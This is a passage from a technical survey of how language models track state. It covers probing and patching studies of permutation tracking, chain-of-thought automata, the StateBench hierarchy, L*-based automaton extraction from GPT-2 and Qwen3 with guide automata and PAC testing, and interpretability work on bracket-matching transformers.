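Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internals of models to see which method they use. Most of their experiments start from Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 160 million parameters. They also used GPT-2, other sizes of both, and versions with random starting weights. They trained or fine-tuned the models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, with the task of outputting the current order after every rearrangement. A Moore machine with six states for three objects, or 120 for five, describes the correct behaviour.

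Li and colleagues considered four algorithms. The sequential one computes the states in order, one per layer. The parallel one finishes within a fixed number of layers, which is possible for three objects but probably not for five. The associative one combines moves in pairs, then fours, then eights, as in the cups example. The parity-associative one starts with parity, which is whether the number of swaps that make up a rearrangement is even or odd. The model finds the parity of the current order by counting the odd moves, which takes only a few layers. It then computes the rest by combining moves in groups.

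Patching can distinguish these algorithms because they move information through the model at different speeds. Li and colleagues took two sequences that differ only in the first move. They ran the model on one and, in a single layer, replaced the activations at the first few positions with those from the other. The final answer changes if the information about the first move is still within those positions, but not if it has already moved past them. Under the associative algorithm, the information that matters for a 16-move sequence is at position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two, position 8 after three and position 16 after four. Patching the first four positions should therefore change the answer after layer two but not after layer three.

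They also trained linear probes in each layer to read the current order, or only its parity, from the activations at each position. The algorithms predict the following:

| Algorithm | Prefix to patch | What a probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position longer with each layer | The order at one more position with each layer |
| Parallel | The whole sequence after a few layers | The order at every position after a few layers |
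| Associative | Twice as long with each layer | The order at twice as many positions with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Twice as long with each layer, but the whole sequence to change the parity | As for associative, but the parity at every position after a few layers |

Some trained models matched the associative pattern and others matched the parity-associative one. Probing and patching always gave the same classification for a given model. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm or the fully parallel one, even for three objects.

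Several other observations fit this division. In the parity-associative models, some attention heads in early layers concentrate on odd moves, as counting those moves requires. The associative models have no such heads. In many of them, a linear probe cannot read the parity in any layer, and in the rest it can do so only in the last layer. When a patch in the middle layers causes parity-associative models to make errors, they give an order with the wrong parity, as expected if the parity has already moved on and the rest of the information has not.

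Whether a model learns the associative or the parity-associative algorithm depends on details unrelated to the task. Changing only the order of the training data could change which one a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were not. Training on parity first made models more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

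Li and colleagues stress that each algorithm must produce its pattern, but that other methods could produce the same patterns. They also leave open whether models track situations in ordinary text this way. Still, the failure to find the sequential pattern is fairly strong evidence against step-by-step updating on this task, because the sequential algorithm would produce a pattern very different from the others.

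The two kinds of model use different mechanisms, but L* would extract the same six-state automaton from each on sequences where both are correct. That automaton would correctly describe both models' outputs, but its transitions would not correspond to steps inside either model. In the associative algorithm, an activation in the middle layers holds the combined effect of the last few moves, which the automaton doesn't represent. The automaton also has no separate variable for parity, which one kind of model computes early and the other may never compute separately.

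### When the model writes the states down

A transformer can get around its fixed number of layers by writing intermediate results, because each token it writes gives it another pass through all the layers. Liu and colleagues found that transformers learn step-by-step solutions when trained to write out the states, with attention that favours recent tokens.

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model that writes out intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on three kinds of state tracking, each with 60 states. The simplest is addition modulo 60, and the hardest is tracking five objects under even rearrangements. The model reads the moves m₁ … mₙ and writes the states q₁, q₂ and so on. To write the next state, it needs only the last state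 it wrote and one more move.

Activation patching showed that the MLPs contribute most to computing the state, especially in the last few of the model's 12 layers. Zhang, Du and colleagues then compared which neurons in these late layers were active for different prompts. Prompts activated nearly the same neurons when they led to the same state, and nearly separate sets when they led to different states. A score combining the two comparisons averaged 0.991 out of a maximum of 1.

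This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the state is also the next token the model has to write. A transformer settles on its next token in its late layers, so any model that gets the answer right might have late neurons that sort prompts by answer.

A simpler test by Zhang, Du and colleagues gives better evidence. When they replaced the last written state with a false one, accuracy on the next state fell to 0.017. A model that relies on the written state would be expected to fail this way, because in these tasks applying the next move to a false state always gives a wrong result. Errors in earlier written states made almost no difference. The model therefore uses the last written state and the next move, as the transition function δ(q, m) does, and the state it carries forward is a visible token.

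Training can change this. A model trained on sequences containing false states reached 0.896 accuracy despite the false state. A probe could then read the correct next state from its activations and, to some extent, the correct previous state. Zhang, Du and colleagues suggest that the model recovers the true state from activations at an earlier position. Once a model can do this, its written steps are no longer a reliable record of the state it uses.

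Writing the states down didn't solve the length problem either. Models trained on sequences of up to 20 moves scored 0.99 at length 20, 0.53 at 23 and 0.00 at 30. An LSTM scored 1.00 throughout.

### Four levels of state tracking

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) asks which kinds of state tracking models can do at all. It sorts tasks into four levels, each of which includes the ones before it, and illustrates them with assignments to variables in a program:

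| Level | What an assignment can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. R-trivial | Set a value once, permanently | `let x = 4` |
| 2. Aperiodic | Replace a value with a new one | `var x = 4` |
| 3. Soluble | Change a value based on itself | `var x = x + 5` |
| 4. General finite | Copy or swap values between variables | `var x = y` |

At level 2, a model only has to find the latest assignment to x. At level 3, every earlier change to x may matter, as with parity. Tracking five shuffled objects belongs to level 4. "Soluble" means the same as "solvable" above.

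The theoretical limits of a transformer depend on how precisely it stores numbers. With a fixed number of bits, a standard transformer can express level 1 and, depending on the details of the arithmetic, perhaps part of level 2. Even with extra precision inside attention, it can't express all of level 2. An idealised transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can express every task up to level 3 and, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no finite task beyond it. The one-layer solution for parity is consistent with these limits because Liu and colleagues allow a different network for each length, whereas the limits apply to a single network that has to be right at every length.

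The paper's benchmark, StateBench, has sequences of 8 to 64,000 assignments. Its results for the various kinds of model need to be kept apart:

- Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained directly on up to 256 assignments, learned levels 1 and 2 at those lengths but broke down on longer sequences. They did not fully learn level 4 even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, generalised perfectly on levels 1 to 3 and partly on level 4.
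- Pretrained models of the Olmo 3 family, with 7 billion parameters and no training on the task, did well on level 1 and reached about 90% on level 2. On level 4 they were no better than chance at any length.
- Four frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna) did well on levels 1 and 2. On levels 3 and 4 they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

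None of the pretrained or frontier models tested reliably solves level 3. The frontier models fail on long inputs, though they may still track state accurately over short ones. The paper calls them reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer. If they did so here, it was not enough to solve level 3 reliably at these lengths.

A model's accuracy also depends on the format of the task. StateBench presents the same assignments in six formats, such as program code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms. On level 1, small pretrained models were near-perfect when the values appeared as "magic numbers" hidden in ordinary text and near chance when they appeared as spreadsheet cells. An automaton extracted from a model using one format may therefore not describe that model in another, even though the correct automaton is the same.

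### Models that follow an automaton only up to some length

Almost all of these transformers match the right automaton up to some length and then stop. What would extraction find in such a model?

Suppose a model correctly tracks the parity of the number of a's in strings of up to 100 letters and rejects everything longer. The prefixes b and bb both contain an even number of a's, but they lead to different states, because adding 99 b's to each gives strings of 100 and 101 letters, and the model accepts only the first. The exact automaton has to record length as well as parity, so it needs 201 states instead of two.

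L* finds the two-state machine if it searches for counterexamples only among strings shorter than 101 letters. If it searches longer strings, it adds more states. Real models rarely fail this neatly, and when their answers past the limit are erratic, L* keeps adding meaningless states until it runs out of time.

For moves along a row of three squares, Adriaensen and Maene recovered the correct machine in all three runs, although the transformers made their first mistake after about 77 symbols on average. The search had stopped before reaching that length. For transformers that generalised badly to longer strings, the method returned a large automaton when it reached its time limit. The small machine better describes what these models do on short strings, but only if it is presented with the length at which it stops being accurate.

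How a model fails can also hint at its mechanism. The models in Li and colleagues' study were accurate up to roughly their training length, after which accuracy fell steeply. In the parity-associative models, the parity of the answer stayed correct at greater lengths than the full order did. In the associative models, both failed at the same length. At some lengths, then, an extractor would get a clean two-state machine from a parity-associative model if it tested only for parity, but not if it tested for the full order. Long strings, usually a nuisance in extraction, are useful here because they distinguish two kinds of model that behave identically on short ones.

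### Hidden states that the model has to infer

In the tasks so far, each symbol changes the state in a known way, but a reader of ordinary text often has to guess the state from indirect evidence. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, studied a simple version of this with sequences from hidden Markov models. The prompt contains the symbols but not the rules or the hidden states, and the language model has to predict the next symbol.

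An ideal predictor, given the rules, would keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities after every symbol. This is step-by-step updating, but the probabilities can take infinitely many values, so they are not a state of a finite automaton. A method that needs less computation looks only at the last few symbols and estimates from the sequence so far what tends to follow them.

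Dai and colleagues tested 12 pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, in 75 settings. The settings varied in the number of symbols, how randomly the hidden state changed and how much each symbol revealed about it. The models' predictions usually approached the ideal ones as the sequence got longer. But of the known algorithms they compared with the models, no single one matched the models in every setting and at every length.

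They then probed and patched one model, Qwen-3-1.7B. In a setting where the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, a probe could read the belief well in the first three layers. Replacing the model's entire activation at the current position with one from another sequence moved its prediction towards that sequence's belief in later layers, but not in the first three. Later computation therefore bypasses the early information, likely because the patch changes only one position and the later layers can still work out the belief from the earlier positions. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also readable but patching failed completely, so a successful probe alone would have been misleading for both models.

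Patching in predictions based on a short window of recent symbols had the strongest effect of the candidates tested. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the ideal predictor from a finite window instead of updating a belief step by step. The evidence comes from small artificial alphabets, and the linear probes used could miss a belief stored in a more complicated form.

If the conclusion is right, an automaton for this behaviour would have windows of recent tokens as its states, as an n-gram model does. Unlike in an n-gram model, the probabilities attached to each state would keep changing, because the language model estimates them from the sequence it has read so far. A fixed PDFA could therefore describe the language model only after a particular opening, and an extractor would have to keep that opening fixed while varying what follows.

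## Can an automaton be extracted from one restricted behaviour?

Keeping the opening fixed is one of several restrictions that make extraction from a language model manageable. The experimenter studies only a small part of the model's behaviour, such as which professions it names after a certain sentence or which decimal numbers it writes. Researchers have extracted automata this way from GPT-2 and, in 2026, from models with up to 30 billion parameters. Some of these automata are small enough to read, but their states depend on choices the experimenter makes before querying the model.

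### Five choices before the first query

Suppose the question is which decimal numbers between 0 and 1 a model writes. The experimenter has to choose:

1. An alphabet. Ten digits and a decimal point make 11 symbols, compared with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.
2. A prompt, such as a request for a number between 0 and 1. It stays the same throughout, and the algorithm varies only what comes after it.
3. A feature of the output to observe. This could be whether the number can end at this point, the most likely next symbol, or the probability of every symbol.
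4. A tolerance, or a number of intervals for quantisation, if the feature is a probability.
5. A distribution of test strings, from which the search for counterexamples draws.

Changing any of these can change the number of states, and the different counts can all be correct. For example, suppose the model ends the number with probability 0.6 after 0.1 and with probability 0.8 after 0.5, and longer continuations do not distinguish the two prefixes. If we record only the most likely next symbol, the prefixes share a state, because ending the number is most likely after both. They also share a state if we divide the probabilities into two equal intervals, because 0.6 and 0.8 are both in the upper half. If we use ten equal intervals, they are in separate states.

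Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, give a general definition of states that are relative to such choices. They call two inputs x and x′ equivalent when

ρ(f(x; c)) = ρ(f(x′; c))  for every c in Γ

Here f(x; c) is the model's output for input x in context c, with fixed parameters, and Γ is the set of contexts considered. The map ρ keeps only the distinctions that matter for the question, for example by reducing a distribution to its most likely token. A class of equivalent inputs is a computation-relative type. The Myhill–Nerode classes are the special case in which the inputs are prefixes, the contexts are all possible continuations, and ρ gives the verdict.

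Most of the five choices fit into this definition. The alphabet limits Γ, while the observed feature and the intervals belong to ρ. A tolerance doesn't fit because the definition requires values to be equal, not just close. The test strings matter in practice because an algorithm that tries only part of Γ may merge inputs of different types.

Park and Choi also propose that the members of a type share a reusable component inside the model, which they call a lifted state. They tested one consequence of this on seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models first learned to label even numbers "positive" from examples that included no multiples of 4, and most extended the label to multiples of 4. The models then learned that multiples of 4 are "negative", with the old examples still in the training data. Most learned the exception but also got worse on the other even numbers. Accuracy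 fell less on multiples of 5, which had the same "positive" label but no connection with the exception.

One would expect this if multiples of 4 and other even numbers shared a component. However, Park and Choi acknowledge that the evidence is only behavioural, and they leave the search for the component to later work. They also grouped the numbers by divisibility instead of working out the types from the model's responses. Their definition is useful for extraction whether or not the hypothesis about components is right.

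### How a guide automaton restricts GPT-2

Even with a small chosen alphabet, GPT-2 still assigns probability to all its other tokens. In *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) therefore run GPT-2 together with a small guide automaton that restricts which symbols the model may produce at each step. A guide for decimals could allow only 0 at the start, then only the decimal point, then any digit, and after that either another digit or the end of the number.

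Suppose the extraction algorithm asks about the prefix 0.3. The answer takes three steps:

1. GPT-2 reads the prompt followed by 0.3 and computes its next-token distribution.
2. The guide has also read 0.3, and its current state supplies a mask, with weight 1 for each allowed symbol and 0 for everything else. Multiplying by the mask removes the forbidden tokens. A sampling rule can remove more, for instance all but the few most likely tokens.
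3. The remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If GPT-2 gave 0.06 to the digit 5, 0.03 to the digit 7 and 0.01 to ending the number, and nothing else remains, they become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The combination of GPT-2 and the guide, called their product, is too large to build in full because GPT-2's own window automaton has about 10^4814 states. Carrasco and colleagues instead build it on demand, computing the distribution for a prefix only when the algorithm queries it.

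Two prefixes go into the same state if the product gives equivalent distributions after every continuation it allows. The definition of "equivalent" needs care, because probabilities of 0 and 0.001 can fall into the same quantisation interval, although the first makes a token impossible and the second only makes it rare. Carrasco and colleagues explain in their work on congruences that quantisation, or a comparison of top-ranked tokens, can be combined with the requirement that the same tokens have non-zero probability.

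Zero probabilities also cause a practical problem. There are 11⁴ = 14,641 strings of four symbols from the decimal alphabet, but only 100 of them consist of "0." and two digits. An ordinary version of L* would query strings such as 7..0, which the product can never generate. Because GPT-2 accepts any text, it would still return a distribution after 7..0, and the algorithm might create states for strings that can't occur. Omit-Zero, the version by Carrasco and colleagues, avoids querying strings of probability zero. After the prefix 0, for instance, it needs to follow only the decimal point.

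### What "the man" was trained in

In their first case study, Carrasco and colleagues look for bias in GPT-2. The guide allows sentences that begin "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" and end with a field such as medicine or art. They test for bias by checking whether the two openings lead to the same state, which happens only if GPT-2 gives equivalent distributions over the fields after both.

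The answer depended on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For "man", the automaton extracted with one tokenizer setting ranked medicine first with 0.57, and the automaton extracted with another ranked art first with 0.72. Someone who saw only one of them would conclude that GPT-2 associates men with whichever subject that automaton ranked first.

The setting can matter this much because GPT-2 processes text as tokens rather than letters. Its vocabulary has one token for "medicine" with a space in front and different tokens for "medicine" without one, and it has learned their probabilities separately. Two settings that treat spaces differently can therefore give GPT-2 different inputs for what looks like the same sentence. It seems better to use the setting that splits the sentence the way GPT-2's training text was split, but even then the finding is about the model and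 the tokenizer together.

The 0.57 and 0.72 are also shares of the combined probability of the two most likely fields, not GPT-2's own probabilities, so the second field had 0.43 in one case and 0.28 in the other. If GPT-2 had given art a probability of 0.018 and the second field 0.007, the automaton would still show 0.72 and 0.28, even though 97.5% of the probability went to other continuations. A reader therefore can't tell from the automaton whether it describes most of what GPT-2 would write after the sentence or a tiny part. They could if the automaton came with a report of how much probability the guide and the sampling rule removed at each state.

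### Decimal numbers, digit by digit or in larger tokens

The second case study is about decimal numbers between 0 and 1. Carrasco and colleagues extracted an automaton from GPT-2 with a guide that allowed single digits. They then generated numbers from the automaton and from GPT-2 under the same guide, and tested whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. A p-value below 0.05 is usually taken as evidence of a real difference. The tests gave p-values of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.86, so they found no significant difference between the two sets.

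A second guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which stand for several digits. This time, the automaton passed a test that sorted the numbers into 10 bins but failed the tests with more bins. If the bins are equally wide, the 10-bin test checks only the first decimal digit, so an automaton that gets the first digit right about as often as GPT-2 does but goes wrong on later digits would pass it.

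The larger alphabet is harder to imitate partly because probability is spread over more tokens. When probabilities are divided into ten intervals, nearly all of the 994 tokens fall in the lowest one, so prefixes that differ mainly in the probabilities they give these less likely tokens share one state. This may explain why the automaton matched the coarse distribution but not the finer one.

The digit automaton's high fidelity doesn't make it the better description of GPT-2, because the single-digit guide makes GPT-2 write numbers in an unusual way. In ordinary text, the tokenizer usually turns the 75 in 0.75 into a single token, so GPT-2 rarely saw a 7 and a 5 as separate tokens there. The other automaton is less accurate, but it describes something closer to how GPT-2 normally writes numbers.

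### How many test strings are enough?

*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes the usual substitute for an equivalence query, which is to test the candidate automaton on random strings. The reliability of the result depends on the sample.

Angluin's 1987 paper includes a formula for how many strings this takes. Suppose the automaton and the model disagree on a randomly sampled string with probability greater than ε, the error rate the experimenter will accept. Then one sampled string fails to reveal a disagreement with probability below 1 − ε, and n independent strings all fail with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).

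An extraction usually makes several equivalence queries, and each could miss an error. Angluin therefore divides the total permitted failure probability, δ, among them. The first gets δ/2, the second δ/4, and so on, which never adds up to more than δ. Numbering the queries from i = 0, the number of strings needed is

n_i = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + (i + 1) ln 2)

For an error of 1% and a failure probability of 1%, the first query needs 100 × (4.605 + 0.693), or about 530 strings. The second needs about 600 and the tenth about 1,150. These numbers are modest and don't depend on the size of the model or the length of the strings.

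The guarantee is called "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to the 99% chance that the sample wasn't misleading, and "approximately" to the remaining error of up to 1%. This error is measured on the distribution that the test strings came from. Suppose the experimenter tests an automaton for decimals on random strings of four symbols from the 11-symbol alphabet. Only 100 of the 14,641 possible strings have the right form, so an automaton that rejects everything is wrong on less than 0.7% of them and meets the 1% standard, even though it rejects every number that the model can write.

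Carrasco and colleagues took their test strings from random walks through the candidate automaton and did not report how many they used. The formula therefore gives no error bound for their automata, and the comparison of generated decimals is better evidence of fidelity.

Another option is to take the test strings from the model's own output. An error of 1% then means the automaton is wrong on at most about 1% of what the model writes, which is closer to what most people want to know. Rare outputs, which may be the ones that matter, would still go largely untested.

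Text sampled from a model can help to test an automaton, but it doesn't replace membership queries for learning one. In *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) studied a learner that sees only valid strings but also knows, after every prefix, whether the string could end there and which symbols could come next. They prove that learning DFAs in this setting is still computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. A language model's truncated output provides the same kind of information. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade show in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* that such data can identify any DFA with at most a given number of states, so the difficulty is computing time. L* avoids this difficulty by choosing which strings to ask about.

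### Extraction from larger models

GPT-2 is small and old. In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) applied the approach to four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, two with 4 billion parameters and two with 30 billion. The prompt asked for a real number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation. The guide had nine states and allowed any number written with digits, a minus sign, a decimal point and the letter e, such as 21.76 or 2.176e1.

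The extracted automaton describes only which of these strings the model could produce, not their probabilities. That set depends on how many tokens the sampling rule removes. If it removes none, every token has at least a tiny probability, so the model can produce every string that the guide allows. The correct automaton is then the guide itself, which makes this case a good test of the method.

The method failed the test at first. With ε and δ both set to 0.001, an automaton with seven or eight states passed the equivalence query for each of the four models. All of these automata were wrong, because they accepted strings that the guide forbids. Half the test strings were random sequences of symbols and half were well-formed numbers, so probably few were the almost-correct numbers that would reveal the error. With both values at 0.0001, extraction from one of the smaller models found the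 correct nine states, but took 419 seconds instead of about 40. By Angluin's formula, the first query would need about 99,000 strings at this precision instead of 7,600.

The result was worse with the recommended sampling settings, which keep only the 20 most likely tokens, then shift probability towards the top ones and drop the least likely of the 20. With these settings, one of the 30-billion-parameter models produced fewer than 100 different outputs. Extraction returned an automaton that accepts nothing, and this automaton passed the equivalence query because the real outputs were so few that random test strings almost never hit one. For example, a random string of seven symbols from this 13-symbol alphabet has about a one in 63 million chance of being 1.23e-1. The guarantee still held, because an automaton that rejects everything was right on at least 99.9% of the test distribution.

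Iturbide and colleagues then asked which beginnings of numbers the models could produce, instead of which complete numbers. With the recommended settings, the extracted automata had four to seven states for almost every model and cut-off. They were consistent with the most common outputs in 3,000 generated texts but left out much of the detail. For example, one of the smaller models produced only 1.23e-1 in those texts. Its extracted automaton had four states, but an exact automaton for the beginnings of this string needs nine, one for each of its eight prefixes (including the empty one) and one for rejection.

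The generated texts show more directly than the automaton that a model asked for a real number always gives the same one. In another experiment, Iturbide and colleagues listed the possible short outputs of one 4-billion-parameter model and added up their probabilities, without using L*. When the prompt asked for a number between −1 and 1, the probability of a negative number was zero. When it asked for a positive integer, the probability of a number with a decimal point was 22%. If a behaviour has few possible outputs, a list is simpler and more reliable than an automaton. Extraction becomes useful when there are too many outputs to list but they follow a simple pattern.

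These experiments show that the method can run on models much larger than GPT-2, and that model size isn't the main obstacle, since wrong automata passed the equivalence query even for simple number formats. The method is also harder to use on the largest commercial models, because their providers generally don't give users the full next-token probabilities it requires.

### What belongs to the model and what to the guide

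When the sampling rule removes nothing, the correct automaton has nine states because the guide has nine, so those states aren't evidence that the model tracks anything. To learn about the model, one has to compare the extracted automaton with the guide. A path that the guide allows but the automaton lacks is an output that the model can't produce under these settings. If two states of the guide lead to different probabilities for the same words, as might happen after "man" and "woman", the difference comes from the model.

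Iturbide and colleagues extracted a seven-state Moore machine from GPT-2. They prompted the model for a number between 0 and 1 and restricted sampling to the 310 most likely tokens. The machine's outputs record whether a number can end at the current point, has to continue, or can't be completed. After "0.", the digits 1 to 6 lead to numbers that GPT-2 can complete, while 0, 7, 8 and 9 lead to the error state. The automaton doesn't explain why the digits differ in this way.

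A related experiment suggests that the absence of numbers of 0.7 and above may be due more to the guide than to GPT-2's preferences. When the sampling rule kept 200 tokens, GPT-2 could choose any digit after "0.", but it could complete the number only after 1 to 5. After the other digits, no allowed token was left, and GPT-2 got stuck in this way with a probability of about 43%. The guide allowed only single digits or the end of the text, whereas ordinary text more often continues after a number with a comma or another word. Without the guide, GPT-2 could also write 0.75 with its token for 75, which this alphabet leaves out.

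The Moore machine also doesn't show how GPT-2 arrives at its ranking of the digits. GPT-2 might be repeating numbers common in its training text or using the words "real number" in the prompt, and the machine would have the same seven states in either case. To find out which it is, an experimenter would have to change the prompt, which creates a new extraction problem, or look at the activations.

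## What do automata, probes and circuits each show about bracket tracking?

Researchers have studied both the activations and the outputs of models that match brackets. They have used probes, traced circuits and, in a few cases, extracted automata. We know the correct automaton in advance, so we can ask which of a model's mistakes each method would reveal.

### Seven live states

Take two types of bracket, round and square, nested at most two deep. There are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 live states, one for each possible stack, plus the reject state. The experimenter observes which symbols the model treats as legal after each prefix, with "end" as one of the options. A correct model gives these answers:

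| Open brackets, outermost first | Legal next | Legal after one correct closing bracket |
|---|---|---|
| none | `(` `[` end | – |
| `(` | `(` `[` `)` | `(` `[` end |
| `[` | `(` `[` `]` | `(` `[` end |
| `(` then `(` | `)` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `[` then `(` | `)` | `(` `[` `]` |
| `(` then `[` | `]` | `(` `[` `)` |
| `[` then `[` | `]` | `(` `[` `]` |

The only legal symbol after either `((` or `[(` is `)`, so the next symbol does not distinguish these two prefixes. Adding `)` to each closes the inner bracket and exposes the outer one, which does distinguish them, because `(()` needs a closing `)` and `[()` needs a closing `]`.

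L* starts with the empty continuation as its only column, so it first compares prefixes only by their legal next symbols. It finds five live rows, because it merges `((` with `[(` and merges the two stacks with a square bracket on top. In this first machine, `[()` leads to the same state as `(`, so the machine allows `)` where the model allows `]`. An equivalence query can return `[()` as a counterexample, which adds the column `)` and separates `((` from `[(`. Another counterexample adds the column `]` and separates the remaining pair. The finished table has eight rows and three columns, and filling it takes 83 membership queries.

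The symbols allowed next depend only on the top bracket and on whether the stack is empty, full or in between. With k bracket types and a maximum depth of at least two, there are 2k + 1 possible sets of allowed next symbols. The number of live states grows with the maximum depth but the number of sets doesn't, so knowing the set reveals less about the state. For three types and a maximum depth of ten, seven sets cover 88,573 live states.

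*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses these sets of legal symbols to score models on one and two bracket types, with a maximum depth of 4 or 8, or no limit. Training a model to classify whole strings instead would require invalid strings, and it is hard to design ones that a model cannot reject by some shortcut. A model that gives the right set after every prefix of a string has also classified the string correctly. This scoring tests the outer bracket only when the string returns to it, so a test that stops after a run of opening brackets does not test the outer bracket.

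### Three faulty trackers

An imperfect model has an automaton of its own. Imagine three models, each with a different fault.

A depth counter tracks how many brackets are open but ignores their types. Extraction returns an automaton with three live states, for depths 0, 1 and 2. It accepts `(]`, so a two-symbol string is enough to reveal the fault.

A last-opener model counts depth correctly but stores the type of the last opening bracket it read, even if that bracket has since closed. It needs five live states, one at depth 0 and two each at depths 1 and 2. After an unbroken run of opening brackets, it allows the right closing bracket. But after `[()` it allows `)` instead of `]`, because the last opening bracket was round. Counting states could miss this error, since a correct model also appears to have five live states if we test only the next symbol. The error is visible in the extracted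 machine's transitions, where `)` leads from `[(` to the state for a single open round bracket instead of a single open square one.

A fading counter tracks the whole stack in prefixes of up to 100 symbols. In longer prefixes with two open brackets, it allows whatever would be legal if only the inner bracket were open. As with the parity model that failed beyond 100 letters, a search limited to short strings returns the machine for the correct rules, which here has seven live states. A search of longer strings can find a counterexample, such as fifty `()` pairs followed by `((`. The machine that matches the fading counter exactly has more than 350 live states.

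None of these machines shows what causes its fault. The depth counter might not encode bracket types at all, or it might encode them in its activations but not use them.

### What the bracket probes read

A probe could help decide between those two explanations. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) describes linear probes that read the depth of each bracket type from the activations of transformers trained on Shuffle-k, a related family of languages. In these languages, each of k bracket types must balance by itself, but different types may cross, so `([)]` is valid.

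The results are selectivity scores, which usually means the probe's accuracy on the true labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary ones. High selectivity suggests that the activations encode the depth and that the probe hasn't just memorised its training examples. The reported values rise from 48.8% with one bracket type to 68.7% with two, 83.6% with four and 85.8% with six.

The paper calls these depths stacks, but they are separate counters. Both counters are at one after `([` and after `[(`, but ordinary bracket matching requires a different closing bracket next in each case. Probes that read all the counters perfectly would therefore not show that a model could handle even the seven-state language.

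An earlier paper, *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025), checked the probing method on a transformer compiled from a hand-written bracket program. The program computes depth, and the probes recovered it with high accuracy. The probes can therefore find depth when a model computes it, but some probes had as many as six layers and might also find depth in a model that does not use it.

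The same problem arises with the faulty trackers. A depth probe would succeed on the depth counter and on the last-opener model, although both make mistakes. Even a probe for the outer bracket might succeed on the last-opener model, which does not use that bracket.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) therefore combines probes with interventions that alter what the model has stored. The transformers have two layers and were trained on 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They chose the right closing bracket at least 98.2% of the time when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back. The paper studies three variables: the top of the stack, the depth, and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. A flat automaton for this language would have about 11 trillion live states, so L* could not extract it in full, but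 probes can take one variable at a time.

### Different algorithms, same automaton

A transformer can handle the outer bracket in `[()` without storing a stack. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reviews a hand-written algorithm that needs only two attention layers:

1. The first attention layer counts each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1, and averages over the prefix. At position t, the result is the depth divided by t.
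2. An MLP turns this number into a separate code for each depth.
3. The second attention layer finds the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. This is the bracket to close next.

In `[()`, the depths after the three symbols are 1, 2 and 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is `[`, so the next closing bracket must be `]`.

Step 1 also suggests how a fading counter could arise. Depths 1 and 2 give averages of 0.1 and 0.2 at position 10, but 0.001 and 0.002 at position 1,000, so the MLP has to distinguish values that are much closer together.

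*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a different construction for one bracket type and depth two. The first stage marks every adjacent matching pair, and the second ignores the marked brackets and marks the adjacent pairs that remain. In `(())(()())`, the first stage leaves `()()`, and the second leaves nothing. As with the two ways of tracking a shuffle, L* would extract the same machine from both algorithms for this language.

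Looking at where a model attends may not be enough to tell the algorithms apart. A model using the hand-written algorithm should attend to the last unclosed bracket in its second layer. However, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can match brackets well without this pattern. "Myopic" methods are those that examine one component at a time.

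Their main proof is about two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Take a prefix and insert β matched pairs, which should not affect what can come next. The attention sum in the second layer then has the form

v + βu

where v comes from the original prefix and u from one inserted pair. The model rescales this sum to a fixed length. If u is not zero, it dominates when β is large, and the information in v about which bracket is still open gets lost. A model that is right at every length therefore needs u = 0, so the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner must cancel.

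Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that spreads attention evenly over all positions and so reveals nothing about brackets. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed in this way, and the models fitted the bracket data with over 99% accuracy. A further proof extends the warning to weights by showing that a large random transformer can be pruned into two networks that compute different functions but share any one chosen weight matrix.

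Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two bracket types nested up to four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. The researchers compared attention patterns across 40 random initialisations and found an average difference of 2.20 or 2.27, depending on how the model encoded positions. Completely random patterns differed by 2.85. The difference fell to 0.24 in one setting where the first layer's output was fixed, so the variety depends partly on how tightly training is constrained.

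The result, from December 2023, is limited in scope. Wen and colleagues say it does not contradict circuit-level attempts to understand a particular model. A circuit that other researchers published two years later fits this well, because one of its attention heads spreads its attention almost evenly.

### A circuit that measures depth by averaging

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, so its role is easier to trace.

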